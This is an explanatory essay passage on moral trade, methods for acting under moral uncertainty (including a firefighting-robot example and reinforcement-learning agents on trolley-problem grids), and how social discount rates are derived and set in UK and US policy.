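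The same difficulty gives people a reason to lie about their values. Suppose Christopher secretly cares only about Oxfam and was always going to give it his $1,000. He can pose as a supporter of gun control to redirect Rebecca's $1,000 to Oxfam as well. Rebecca believes she has cancelled out an opponent's donation, but Christopher was never going to make one. Nash bargaining also gives people a reason to lie. In the original Ann and Bob example, suppose Bob claims that Y is worth only 0.85 to him instead of 1. The solution becomes a lottery with about an 87% chance of Y and a 13% chance of Z, which is worth about 1.13 to him by his true preferences.

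Extortion goes further by creating the harm that other people then pay to remove. Someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat, hoping that someone like Victoria will pay him to stop. Ord accepts that such incentives could use up much of the gain from moral trade, but doubts that they could make things worse overall, since people who expected that would stop making offers. This seems too optimistic when many buyers act separately. Each payment may do some good, but the buyers' combined willingness to pay attracts more extortionists. Buyers could refuse to pay anyone who caused a problem to profit from it, but they would need to know what that person would have done otherwise.

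Even an honest trade is sure to be an improvement only by the standards of the people who make it. Someone who thinks Oxfam does harm would have preferred Rebecca and Christopher to waste their money.

### Values that almost nobody shares

Suppose Dana cares a great deal about moths and nobody else cares about them. She will lose any vote in which moths compete with something other people want. But mowing a meadow two weeks late, after the moths have hatched, might cost a farmer only $20. With $1,000, Dana could protect 50 meadows by paying farmers to wait. She couldn't persuade even one farmer to stop growing wheat if that would cost the farmer $20,000.

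Someone like Dana therefore does best to seek goods that other people barely mind providing, and to avoid contests over things they value highly. She can also offer concessions in exchange for what she wants. Ord gives the example of a small single-issue party that holds the balance of power in a parliament. It votes for several of the government's major bills, and in return the government adopts the one policy the party cares about most. People who differ only in patience can make similar exchanges.

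Rare values have some advantages in trade. No other buyers compete with Dana for late mowing, and she can be fairly sure that the farmers wouldn't have mowed late anyway. But she has no allies to share the cost with, and once farmers know how much she cares, they can ask for far more than $20.

### One person, several moral theories

A person who is unsure which values are right faces much the same problem as a group whose members value different things. Philosophers call this kind of uncertainty moral uncertainty. A credence is the person's degree of confidence in a moral theory, and an option's choiceworthiness is its score under a theory.

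Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, provide a useful test case. A firefighting robot has time to deal with only one of two burning rooms. In the right-hand room it can see a collapsed person, who will die without its help. Four people live behind the closed door on the left, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home. A utilitarian, who wants to save as many people as possible on average, would choose the left room, where the expected number is two. Under a rule-based theory, the robot has a near-absolute duty to help a person it can see is in danger, so it should choose the right room. The robot has these credences and scores:

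| | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian theory | 99% | −1 | −2 |
| Rule-based theory | 1% | −10,000 | −1,000 |

The simplest approach, known as "my favourite theory", is to act on the theory with the highest credence, which sends the robot left. But the result can depend on how we count theories. Newberry and Ord describe someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism, the view that people should pursue only their own interests. If utilitarianism comes in ten equally plausible versions, each has a credence of 9%, and egoism becomes the favourite. The approach also ignores stakes. We would follow a theory with 51% credence that slightly favours one option, even if that option is a catastrophe under a theory with 49% credence.

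To maximise expected choiceworthiness, the robot multiplies each score by its credence in the theory and adds the results. This is Harsanyi's weighted sum, with theories instead of people and credences as the weights. The left room scores 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99, and the right room scores −11.98. The robot goes right, even though the theory it is 99% sure of favours going left. It would go left only if its credence in the rule-based theory fell below about 0.01%. Critics call this fanaticism, because a theory that almost nobody believes can determine the decision if the stakes it assigns are large enough.

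Some sensitivity to stakes is hard to give up, however. Someone who is 40% sure that eating meat is as bad as cannibalism, and who only slightly prefers its taste, has good reason to order the vegetables. A more basic difficulty is that a figure like −10,000, which compares a broken duty with a lost life, requires a common scale for two theories, and philosophers disagree about whether one exists.

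Variance normalisation puts theories on a common scale by giving their scores the same spread. For each theory, we subtract the average score and divide by the standard deviation. In the robot's case, the rooms then score +1 and −1 under the utilitarian theory and −1 and +1 under the rule-based theory. Weighting these scores by credence gives the left room 0.98 and the right room −0.98, so the robot goes left.

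The drawback, as when we rescaled Ann's and Bob's utilities, is that a hopeless option can change the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give the example of a donor who is unsure whether animals count morally:

| | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 |
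| Disease control | 15 | 9 |
| Painful experiments on rats | −50 | 0 |

If the donor's credence is evenly split and nobody has proposed the experiments, disease control has the highest normalised total. Adding the experiments greatly increases the spread in the first column, which shrinks the normalised differences between the other three projects there, and cash transfers win instead. We can avoid this by leaving out any option that another option beats under every theory when we measure the spread.

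Szabo and colleagues propose using the median score, weighting each theory by its credence. The medians are −1 for the left room and −2 for the right, so the robot goes left. They prove that this rule is never fanatical. But when there are only two theories, the median is always the score given by the one with more than half of the credence, so the size of the stakes makes no difference, just as when acting on a favourite theory.

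### A parliament of theories

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) suggests imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates negotiate believing that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. The delegates' belief in the lottery gives minorities some bargaining power, and choosing the option with the most votes prevents one with almost no support from winning by luck.

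In the robot's parliament, 99 delegates favour the left room and one favours the right. The lone delegate gets no extra votes, however large the stakes. The majority expects a 1% chance of losing one point, so it would give up to 0.01 points for a compromise that wins over the last delegate. If every such compromise would require giving up more, the robot goes left.

A parliament still has the usual problems of voting. If three theories with equal credence rank three options in the way that Alice, Bob and Carol ranked the household jobs, votes between pairs of options form a cycle. The result also depends on how many decisions the parliament considers at once. If it considers them one by one, it misses chances to trade a concession on one for a concession on another. Considering a lifetime of decisions together would solve this, but nobody could do it.

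Greaves and Cotton-Barratt drop the voting and apply Nash's solution directly. Each theory's gain is raised to the power of its credence, and the best option has the largest product. No real negotiation takes place, so someone has to choose the disagreement point. One candidate is the worst available score under each theory, which is −2 and −10,000 for the robot. If the robot goes left with probability *q*, the gains are *q* and 9,000 × (1 − *q*), and the product is

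q^0.99 × (9,000 × (1 − q))^0.01

This is largest when *q* is 0.99. The 9,000 makes no difference, because it multiplies the product by the same amount for every *q*.

With a different disagreement point, the 1% theory can again determine the choice. Suppose the fire will spread if the theories fail to agree, and this outcome scores −1,002 under the utilitarian theory and −10,900 under the rule-based one. The solution is then to go right with certainty. The utilitarian theory prefers the left room by only one point, which hardly matters compared with a loss of about 1,000, so its bargaining position is very weak, like Bob's when Ann threatened his car.

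Kaczmarek and colleagues base the disagreement point on ownership. They treat each theory as owning a share of the person's resources equal to its credence, which it can spend or trade. A theory with 1% credence therefore controls 1% of a charity budget, whatever stakes it assigns. Their example is Jane, a donor torn between the view that creating happy people is good and the view that creating anyone is wrong. If she splits her money between a fertility charity and a contraception charity, the effects cancel out. Both views rate malaria nets as better than nothing, so the theories' representatives would agree to spend everything on nets. This is the same deal that Rebecca and Christopher made, but between two views within one person. When a choice can't be divided, as with the robot, each theory gets a lottery ticket instead. In one version of the proposal, the person then takes the option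 most likely to win the lottery, which is the left room.

The outcome of bargaining also depends on how we group decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine that Jenny has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to local homeless people or to efforts to prevent human extinction. The donation matters far more under utilitarianism, and the killing matters far more under common-sense morality. If she treats this as one decision, the bargaining solution is to let the two die and fund the work on extinction, which scores 9 out of a possible 10 under both theories. If she treats it as two, the solution is to toss a coin for each, so she might end up killing someone. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that she should consider every plan she can decide on now, which covers both choices. That helps Jenny,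 but helps less when an agent can't foresee its later decisions.

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining to be worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves the question open.

### Trolley problems on a grid

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, turned two rules of this kind into training methods. Their agents moved around small grids based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards someone else. The researchers wrote one reward function for utilitarianism and another for a form of deontology (ethics based on duties and rules). The utilitarian function counted every harm, while the deontological one counted mainly the harms that the agent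 itself caused.

In Nash voting, named after the Nash equilibrium rather than the Nash bargaining solution, each theory has a fixed budget of votes to use for or against actions. The votes are weighted by credence, and each theory's voting policy is learned in competition with the others. In variance voting, the agent estimates how much future reward each action will bring under each theory, normalises these estimates by their variance, and adds them up, weighted by credence.

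Nash voting was insensitive to stakes. In the basic trolley problem, the theory with more credence determined the choice however many people were on the track, because saving votes had no benefit for either theory. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row and didn't know the stakes of the second, it learned to save some votes. Variance voting was sensitive to the stakes in both cases.

In another grid, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley (−1 under utilitarianism, −4 under deontology), do nothing and let the trolley hit a larger group of X people (−X and 0), or compromise by diverting it towards two people (−2 and −1). Nash voting almost never chose the compromise, while variance voting chose it whenever the credences were fairly close.

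Variance voting failed a different test, in which the researchers added a "doomsday" action that was terrible under both theories, with scores of −300 and −10. The agent never chose this action, but adding it often changed the agent's decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. Like the rat experiments, the doomsday action increased the spread of the utilitarian scores and so reduced the weight of every other utilitarian concern. It did not affect decisions under Nash voting.

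These were toy problems with hand-written scores. They illustrate how the rules behave but don't show that anyone could write such scores for real situations. In later work, *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) argue that a robot should lower its credence in a theory where the theory is hard to apply. They move the firefighting robot to a hospital in a blockaded country, where it can save either a patient or a stock of scarce insulin. The insulin would save more lives if the blockade lasted, but the robot has little time to work out whether it will. Szabo and Modgil therefore lower the credence in utilitarianism when the robot evaluates saving the insulin, but not when it evaluates saving the patient.

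Using different credences for different actions can violate the Pareto principle. Suppose action A scores 10 under utilitarianism and 2 under deontology, while action B scores 9 and 1. A is better under both theories. But if the credence in utilitarianism is 10% for A and 90% for B, A totals 2.8 and B totals 8.2. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and they don't think the violation is necessarily a fault. The insulin case has a simpler solution, though. Whether the blockade will last is a question of fact, so the robot could keep its credences fixed and include its doubts about the forecast when it calculates the utilitarian score. The total would then always favour an option that is better under every theory.

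## From the value of wellbeing to a discount rate for money

A planner who has settled whose values count still has to compare benefits that arrive at different dates. Millner and Heal give the example of the Roman aqueduct at Segovia in Spain, which supplied the town with water for over 1,800 years. Most of the people who drank from it were born long after those who paid for it. Governments today judge such projects with a social discount rate, and over long periods small differences in the rate greatly change what a benefit is worth now. A benefit of $1 million in 200 years is worth about $137,000 today at 1% a year, $392 at 4% and $1.33 at 7%.

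These rates apply to money after inflation, or more exactly to consumption, the goods and services that people use. The Ramsey rule derives such a rate from the weight given to later wellbeing and the amount of wellbeing that an extra dollar will produce at that later time. The rule goes back to a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose a society wants to maximise total wellbeing over time but discounts later wellbeing at a rate δ, the pure rate of time preference. Economists usually assume that the wellbeing an extra dollar adds is proportional to 1/c^η, where c is the person's consumption. The exponent η, called the elasticity of marginal utility, determines how fast this added wellbeing falls as consumption rises.

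If consumption grows at a rate g, then in t years it will be e^(gt) times today's level. An extra dollar will then add only e^(−ηgt) times as much wellbeing as it does now, and society multiplies that wellbeing by e^(−δt) because it comes later. A dollar in t years is therefore worth

e^(−δt) × e^(−ηgt) = e^(−(δ + ηg)t)

dollars today, so

rate = δ + ηg

The formula is exact when growth and discounting are continuous, and nearly exact for small yearly rates. If δ is 1%, η is 1.5 and g is 2%, the discount rate is 4%. In a century people will be about seven times as rich, and an extra dollar will add about a twentieth as much wellbeing as it does now. Impatience alone would reduce the dollar's value only to 37%.

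If people become poorer, the second term is negative. With δ = 0, η = 2 and consumption shrinking by 1% a year, the discount rate is −2%, so a dollar next year is worth more than a dollar now.

### What η measures

The economist Arthur Okun pictured redistribution as carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket. Suppose Ann has twice Bob's income, and the government takes a dollar from her to give to him. An extra dollar adds 2^η times as much wellbeing for Bob as for Ann, so the transfer is worthwhile if more than 1/2^η of it reaches him. That means more than half the dollar if η = 1, and more than a quarter if η = 2. If η = 0, any leak makes the transfer a mistake.

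The Ramsey rule applies the same judgement to people living at different times. If growth continues, saving for the future takes from poorer people to give to richer ones. A high η therefore gives more weight to the poor among the living, but it also weakens the case for sacrifices for descendants who will be better off than we are.

The Green Book, published by the UK finance ministry, HM Treasury, explains how officials should judge public spending. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, written for the Treasury, found that it set η at 1 for comparisons between dates and 1.3 for comparisons between richer and poorer people today. They recommended 1.25 for both, so that an extra pound counts 2.4 times as much for someone with half the income. The two values don't have to be equal, since a person might mind inequality between neighbours more than inequality between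 people living centuries apart, but a government that uses different values ought to have a reason.

### Growth that might not happen

So far the rule treats future growth as known. Suppose instead that people in the future will have an income of either 50 or 150, with equal chances, so their average income is 100. With η = 1, the value of an extra dollar to them is proportional to 1/50 in the bad case and 1/150 in the good one, which averages 0.0133, compared with 0.01 for a certain income of 100. The uncertainty makes the extra dollar a third more valuable on average, which lowers the discount rate.

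The correction to the Ramsey rule depends on how we define average growth. Suppose each year's growth in the logarithm of consumption follows a bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation σ, independently of other years. Then

rate = δ + ηm − ½η²σ²

Some economists instead define average growth, g, as the growth rate of expected consumption. This is higher than m by ½σ², and the same rule becomes

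rate = δ + ηg − ½η(η + 1)σ²

With δ = 0, η = 2, m = 2% and σ = 3%, the first version gives 4% − 0.18% = 3.82%. The corresponding g is 2.045%, so the second version gives 4.09% − 0.27%, which is also 3.82%. Using g in the first version or m in the second gives a slightly wrong answer.

Ordinary ups and downs in the economy therefore hardly affect the rate. Rare disasters matter more, and Freeman and Groom subtract half a percentage point for severe shocks such as deep recessions. Long-lasting changes in growth also matter, because their effects accumulate. Using UK consumption data from 1830 to 2025, the review found that yearly fluctuations were too small and short-lived to justify much lower rates for distant dates. But uncertainty about whether the economy might settle into a long period of slower growth lowered the rate by about 0.75 percentage points at a horizon of 100 years.

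### Similar rates from different values

Two people can agree on a rate for opposite reasons. In a survey by Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, three philosophers chose δ = 0 and η = 2. They gave no weight to impatience and a great deal to inequality. The official formula in HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), published in February, had η = 1 and started from 1.5%. Only 0.5% of that was pure time preference, and the remaining 1% was an allowance for catastrophes and other risks that officials don't normally include in their forecasts. The two formulas give these rates:

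| Growth in consumption | Three philosophers | HM Treasury, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| 0% | 0% | 1.5% |

At 2% growth, the philosophers and the Treasury both favour discounting future money at about 4%, though the philosophers' rate is slightly higher than the Treasury's was. They would respond differently to bad economic news, because the philosophers wouldn't discount future money at all if growth stopped.

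The best-known dispute over these numbers concerns climate change. Nicholas Stern, who led a 2006 review of the subject for the UK government, wanted equal concern for every generation. He set δ at only 0.1% a year, to allow for the chance of human extinction. The economist William Nordhaus based his rate on the long-run return to capital. Eden (2023), in *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate*, puts Stern's social discount rate at 1.5% and Nordhaus's at 6%. At Stern's rate, society should be willing to pay about $226,000 today to prevent $1 million of damage in a century, compared with about $2,900 at Nordhaus's.

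The same sensitivity appears in official estimates of the social cost of carbon, the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide causes. Nesje and colleagues report that raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% cut the estimate to a seventh in the model that the first Trump administration used. New York State lowered its rate from 3% to 2%, and its estimate rose from $40 to $125.

### The case for market rates

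Supporters of market rates argue from opportunity cost. Suppose a sea wall costs $1 million and will prevent $4 million of damage in 50 years, a return of about 2.8% a year. If other investments earn 5%, the $1 million could grow to about $11.5 million in that time. People in 50 years could repair the damage and still have $7.5 million left, so building the wall would be a poor way to help them.

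The market rate is also supposed to reflect what people want. Suppose Alice would give up a dollar today for $1.03 next year, and the market offers $1.05. She will save more, which makes each dollar she has left to spend today more valuable to her, until she needs $1.05 to give up another. An impatient person like Bob borrows until he reaches the same point. In a perfect market, everyone's willingness to trade a little consumption now for a little later therefore matches both the interest rate and the return on investment, however patient they are. Millner and Heal show that this holds for every date and every state of the world, provided people can trade claims on all of them. On this view, a government doesn't need to choose δ or η, because its citizens' choices already provide the rate.

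The opportunity-cost argument works only if someone would invest the money and keep reinvesting the proceeds for 50 years. If the alternative to the wall is a tax cut that people spend on holidays, their grandchildren get neither the wall nor the $11.5 million. Parfit usefully advises counting opportunity costs where they exist. A government that could set up a lasting fund should compare the wall with it, but shouldn't assume that the fund exists.

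Markets for payments in the distant future are also mostly missing. Freeman and Groom list Bank of England yields on inflation-protected UK government bonds for terms of up to 40 years. Few assets offer a payment in 200 years, and the people who would receive it can't bid today. Even the prices that exist may be poor guides. They partly reflect the choices of impatient people, who sometimes regret how little they saved. Investors may also trade because they hold incompatible forecasts, as the duellists did, so a price can reflect bets that cannot all pay off. Millner and Heal add that current prices come from an economy with uncorrected problems such as pollution, so they may differ from the prices that would hold once a large policy had corrected those problems.

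Someone who supports using market rates must also choose which market rate to use. Nordhaus's 6% is a return on risky capital investments. Inflation-protected government bonds, which are much safer, paid between 1.7% and 2.2% in June 2026. Part of the gap between Nordhaus's rate and Stern's is therefore compensation for risk rather than for waiting.

### The case for ethical parameters

Economists who take the ethical approach treat the discount rate as a judgement about who should get what, like the judgements behind an income tax. They state how much society cares about inequality and delay, then calculate the rate. One advantage is that critics can see and dispute each judgement. A market rate contains such judgements too, because it depends on how wealth is distributed and on the preferences of people who are alive to trade.

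Their opponents reply that a few experts should not replace the public's choices with their own values, and that science cannot settle which values are right. There is a lot of room for disagreement. HM Treasury's guidance reports plausible values of δ from 0 to 1%, and cites estimates of η from 1 to 1.5. With 2% growth, these give discount rates from 2% to 4%. At those rates, a million dollars in 200 years is worth between $392 and about $19,000 today.

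The charge of paternalism is strongest when the same people pay for a project and benefit from it. If citizens would rather have money now than a better road in ten years, a planner needs a good reason to overrule them. The charge is weaker when the benefits go to people who aren't born yet. Giving their interests more weight than the market does may burden present taxpayers too much, but it doesn't override any choice the unborn have made.

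### Old and young today

But generations overlap, and Eden shows that this makes the two cases hard to separate. Suppose people can save and borrow at 5%, while society discounts the consumption of future generations at 2%. Giving $100 to an 80-year-old today is then as good as giving about $328 in 60 years to someone who will be 80 then. That person is 20 now. At 5%, she would be just as happy with about $18 today as with $328 at 80. If society respects her choice, giving her about $18 today is as good as giving $100 to an 80-year-old today.

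Eden's example uses the rates from the climate dispute. With a market rate of 6% and a social rate of 1.5%, it is better to give $6 to a 20-year-old than $100 to an 80-year-old. The argument makes few assumptions about what people want. Its central premise is that society respects how each person would spread consumption over their own life.

In a more specific model, Eden assumes that people discount their own future wellbeing at 4% a year, that η is 1, and that society cares equally about every generation. The best policy then gives 80-year-olds a tenth of what 20-year-olds consume. Everyone would like to consume more when young, so a permanent shift towards youth makes every later generation better off over its whole life. Only people who are already old lose, and later generations far outnumber them. If people did not discount their own future wellbeing, equal consumption at every age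 would be best. Eden sets aside existing pension promises and the harm that taxes do to the economy, because the aim is to examine the goal itself, not to recommend a budget.

Few people who want a low rate for climate policy also want to impoverish pensioners. They can avoid the conclusion by disregarding young people's impatience about their own old age, but this is the paternalism that supporters of market rates object to. They can also argue that the right market rate for comparison is the one on safe government bonds, about 2%. A social rate of 2% would then equal the market rate, and this argument would no longer favour the young. The conflict is serious only for someone who accepts both a high market rate and a much lower social one.

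### What experts recommend

In 2018 Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje published a survey of economists who had written about discounting. They identified 627 such economists and received 197 responses. The median recommended rate for horizons over 100 years was 2%, the mean was 2.27%, and 77% of those who gave an acceptable range included 2% in it.

The same four researchers then put the same questions to philosophers. They found only 46 with relevant publications, of whom 29 responded and 15 answered at least some of the numerical questions. The 11 who named a rate had a median of 2.4% and a mean of 2.27%, the same mean as the economists. All but one found 2% acceptable. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups' rates, but with only 11 philosophers the test could have missed a fairly large one. Many philosophers declined to give numbers because they disliked reducing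 the question to the Ramsey rule.

The groups differed more in their reasons. The median δ was 0.5% among economists and close to zero among philosophers, while the median η was 1 for economists and 1.25 for philosophers. The philosophers' lower δ reduces the rate and their higher η raises it, so the differences largely cancelled out. When Nesje and colleagues put each group's medians into an updated version of Nordhaus's climate model, the social cost of carbon in 2020 was $227 per tonne for economists and $219 for philosophers. With either set of values, the model limited warming to about 1.4°C by 2100.

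These figures depend on how the researchers combined the answers. Taking the median of each parameter separately gave δ = 0.075% and η = 1.25 for the philosophers, a pair that none of them had chosen. When the researchers ran the model once for each philosopher and took the median result, the cost of carbon fell to $112 and warming rose to 1.8°C. The same method lowered the economists' cost of carbon to $130. The method of combining answers mattered far more than whether the experts were philosophers or economists.

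Christian Gollier, Frederick van der Ploeg and Jiakun Zheng later surveyed economists about whether to use different rates for different projects. According to AMSE (2024), the economics school at Aix-Marseille, they found that project-specific rates are important in theory but that there is a reluctance to adjust rates in practice. Similarly, many of the academics Freeman and Groom consulted strongly favoured adjusting the rate for each project's risk, but the review judged that this would be too much work for most projects and that the UK evidence was too limited.

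### Official rates

The White House budget office's guide to judging regulations is called Circular A-4. In the 2003 version, the office told agencies to use discount rates of both 3%, based on returns to savers, and 7%, based on returns to private capital. A 2023 revision replaced these with 2% for effects within 30 years. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 version. A benefit of $1 million in 30 years is worth $552,000 today at 2%, $412,000 at 3% and $131,000 at 7%, so the choice of rate can determine whether a regulation's benefits exceed its costs.

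The UK Treasury based its discount rate on private returns until 2003, when it adopted the ethical approach. The resulting rate of 3.5% lasted until 2026. University of York (2026) reports that the chancellor, John Healey, confirmed a cut to 3% in the autumn Budget, and that ministers accepted 15 of Freeman and Groom's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The government also promised to review the rate every five years.

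Freeman and Groom reached 3% by combining both approaches. Their version of the Ramsey rule used δ = 0.5%, η = 1.25 and growth of 1.5%, with half a point off for rare disasters:

0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%

They rounded this up to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, their own survey and other countries' rules. They then added 1 percentage point for risk, because most public projects bring the largest benefits when people are already well off. Their welfare model implied an addition of about 0.5 points, and market returns implied 1.9 points.

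Other projects help most in bad times. For pandemic preparedness and similar protection, the review recommended subtracting 0.5% instead of adding 1%, which gives a rate of 1.5%. A £1 million benefit in 30 years would then be worth £640,000 today instead of £412,000.

The review also recommended lower rates for later years: 2.5% for years 31 to 75 and 2.25% for years 76 to 125. Each rate applies only to its own years, so a benefit in year 100 is discounted at 3% for 30 years, 2.5% for 45 and 2.25% for 25. A million pounds in 100 years is then worth about £78,000 today, compared with £51,000 under the February schedule, which started at 3.5%. Beyond 125 years, the review recommended that officials analyse the effects on wellbeing directly, because tiny errors in the rate would change the result too much.

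Health needs separate treatment because an extra year of life doesn't become less valuable as people grow richer. The February guidance therefore left out the 2% wealth effect and discounted health at 1.5%. Freeman and Groom preferred to convert health into money, increase that value by about 2% a year, and discount it at the standard rate. With the old 3.5% rate, the two methods give almost the same answer.

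The February guidance also required a second calculation, with δ set to zero, for projects lasting more than 50 years. HM Treasury had accepted Stern's argument that impatience cannot justify large and irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present. Freeman and Groom wanted to drop the second calculation and use a single rate. For projects that affect later generations, they recommended that officials publish the undiscounted costs and benefits for each period and discuss fairness separately.

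## Whether future wellbeing should count for less

Growth and risk are reasons to discount future money. The pure rate of time preference, δ, is more controversial because it gives wellbeing itself less weight merely for coming later. In *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) calculate that at 2% a year, a life starting in 35 years counts for about half as much as an identical life starting now.

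### The argument from impartiality

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". Frank Ramsey agreed, calling it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments in his 1928 paper on saving. He was less strict in a talk to friends, which Beard and Kaczmarek quote in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*. He said that he saw time in perspective, as he saw space, and that the eventual death of everything had almost no present value.

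The argument for impartiality has three premises:

1. How much a person's wellbeing matters depends only on facts that are morally relevant in themselves, such as how badly off the person is or what they deserve.
2. The date at which the person lives is not such a fact.
3. When a planner compares policies, the weight on each person's wellbeing should match how much it matters.

So the planner should set δ at zero. The planner may still consider that later people will probably be richer, or may never exist, because these facts matter whatever the date.

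In *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, Parfit (1981) argued that such rates are unjustified. He and the economist Tyler Cowen later asked readers to imagine learning, at 21, that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted more dessert. With δ at only 1%, one death in Cleopatra's time would count as much as about 440 million deaths 2,000 years later.

Cowen also argued that discounting conflicts with the Pareto principle. Suppose Sarah could live either in this century, with a lifetime wellbeing of 100, or a century later, with 101. The later life is better for her, and the choice affects nobody else. But with δ at 1%, a planner values the later life at only 37 and chooses the earlier one. The example assumes that the same person could be born a hundred years later, which some philosophers doubt.

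Many people are impatient about their own lives, but Chichilnisky and colleagues see no reason why that should justify favouring other people born earlier.

### People close to us

Most people accept that parents may care more about their own children than about strangers, without thinking that strangers' wellbeing is worth less. So the weight a planner gives to each person's wellbeing may not need to match how much it matters in itself. Mogensen's *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* applies this idea to time. The next generation are our children and the one after that are our grandchildren. Our ties weaken with each further generation, so we may give each one less weight than the one before.

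Parfit objected that this can't justify a constant yearly rate. Kinship adds something to the concern that we owe to any stranger, and that basic concern remains after the addition has faded. Suppose a stranger counts for 1 and our own child for 5, that the extra 4 halves with each generation, and that generations are 30 years apart:

| | Weight | Yearly decline since the previous generation |
|---|---|---|
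| Child | 5 | |
| Grandchild | 3 | 1.7% |
| Great-grandchild | 2 | 1.4% |
| Great-great-grandchild | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Very distant descendant | just above 1 | almost 0% |

A constant discount rate soon takes the weight below 1. Nordhaus used a δ of 1.5%, and Mogensen calculates that over 500 years this makes one person alive now count as much as 1,710 people then. Since distant descendants should count for at least as much as present strangers, accepting that figure means valuing one of your own people at least as much as 1,710 strangers alive today, which Mogensen considers excessive clan loyalty.

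If the discount rate is lower for more distant generations, each generation will want to revise the previous generation's plans. Mogensen doesn't find this irrational, because the generations are different people with different loyalties.

However, kinship is no reason to give strangers' wellbeing more or less weight depending on when they live. When a rich country chooses between giving aid to poor countries now and protecting them from climate damage later, the people who pay are mostly unrelated to the people who benefit in either case. On this view, the people paying should set δ, the discount rate on future wellbeing, to zero when they compare the two groups.

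Mogensen replies that climate policy is a decision for everyone alive now to make together. He imagines two mothers who don't know each other. Each has a child who is drowning, and so is a third person neither mother knows. By working together, the mothers can save two of the three. Neither mother individually has a reason to prefer saving both children to saving her own child and the stranger, but together they do. Similarly, everyone alive now may have a joint reason to favour the next generation, who are their children. That is a plausible defence of some partiality. But future people also have claims on us simply as people, and those claims don't weaken with each generation, so even a joint reason supports only a discount rate that falls towards zero.

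Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency, and special obligations*, goes further and argues that nearness in time strengthens duties even between strangers. In his example, someone trapped in a bunker can disarm one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other 6,000 people in seventy years. Many people he asked would save the 5,000. A δ of just 0.26% is enough to support their choice, but over 2,000 years the same rate would favour saving 5,000 people over saving 900,000. Lloyd therefore thinks the weight must level off above zero as the delay grows.

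Survey evidence on these intuitions is mixed. Lloyd discusses a 2003 study by Shane Frederick, in which 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution in 100 years was as bad as one next year. But the median respondent thought a programme would have to save 324 lives in 100 years to be as good as one that saves 100 lives this year. Lloyd points out that people can consistently think the two deaths equally bad and still feel a stronger duty to prevent the earlier one. Frederick suspected that respondents took the question as a hint that later lives should count for less. They may also have doubted that the distant benefits would arrive.

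### How much an impartial planner would save

Suppose someone owns a resource that grows by 5% a year and plans to use it all at once. If wellbeing rises in proportion to the amount used, waiting another year always produces 5% more wellbeing, so it is always better to wait and the resource is never used. Beard and Kaczmarek compare this person to a miser who lives in poverty while growing rich.

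A little impatience doesn't solve the problem. If δ is 1%, each year of waiting still makes the splurge about 4% more valuable. A better solution is to drop the assumption that wellbeing rises in proportion to consumption. If η, the elasticity of marginal utility, is high, people have a reason to spread consumption over time.

Kenneth Arrow accepted that equal treatment of generations was a reasonable ethical demand, but thought it required unacceptable sacrifices from people alive now. A simple model shows how the size of the sacrifice depends on η. Suppose all income is a return on wealth, at a rate r, and people save a fraction s of it. Wealth and consumption then grow at a rate g = sr. On the best path, the Ramsey rule requires r = δ + ηg, so

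s = (r − δ)/(ηr)

With δ = 0, this becomes s = 1/η, whatever the return. If r is 5%, the best saving rates are:

| η | Saving with δ = 0 | Saving with δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 53% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% |
| 4 | 25% | 20% |

*A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting* (Mintz-Woo 2021) gives the usual range of η as 0.5 to 4. If η is 1 or less and δ is zero, there is no best plan, because saving more is always better but saving everything leaves nothing to live on. When η is higher, its value can matter more than that of δ. For example, starting from η = 1.5 and δ = 0, raising η to 2 reduces saving more than raising δ to 1%.

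These saving rates are high partly because people in the model can grow richer only by saving. Suppose instead that capital earns a third of all income, technical progress drives long-run growth and the population is constant. Capital is then worth 1/(3r) years of income, and making it grow at a rate g takes g/(3r) of income. With δ = 0, the Ramsey rule makes g/r equal to 1/η, so people should save 1/(3η) of their income. The resulting rates are not extreme, at 22% when η is 1.5 and 17% when η is 2.

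Even if impartiality required great sacrifices, discounting would be an odd way to limit them. Utilitarianism also seems to require rich people to give away most of their wealth. People who find this excessive usually conclude that morality lets the rich keep more, not that the suffering of the poor matters less. A defender of discounting could reply that it is worse to demand sacrifices for people who will be richer than we are, but η already takes their wealth into account.

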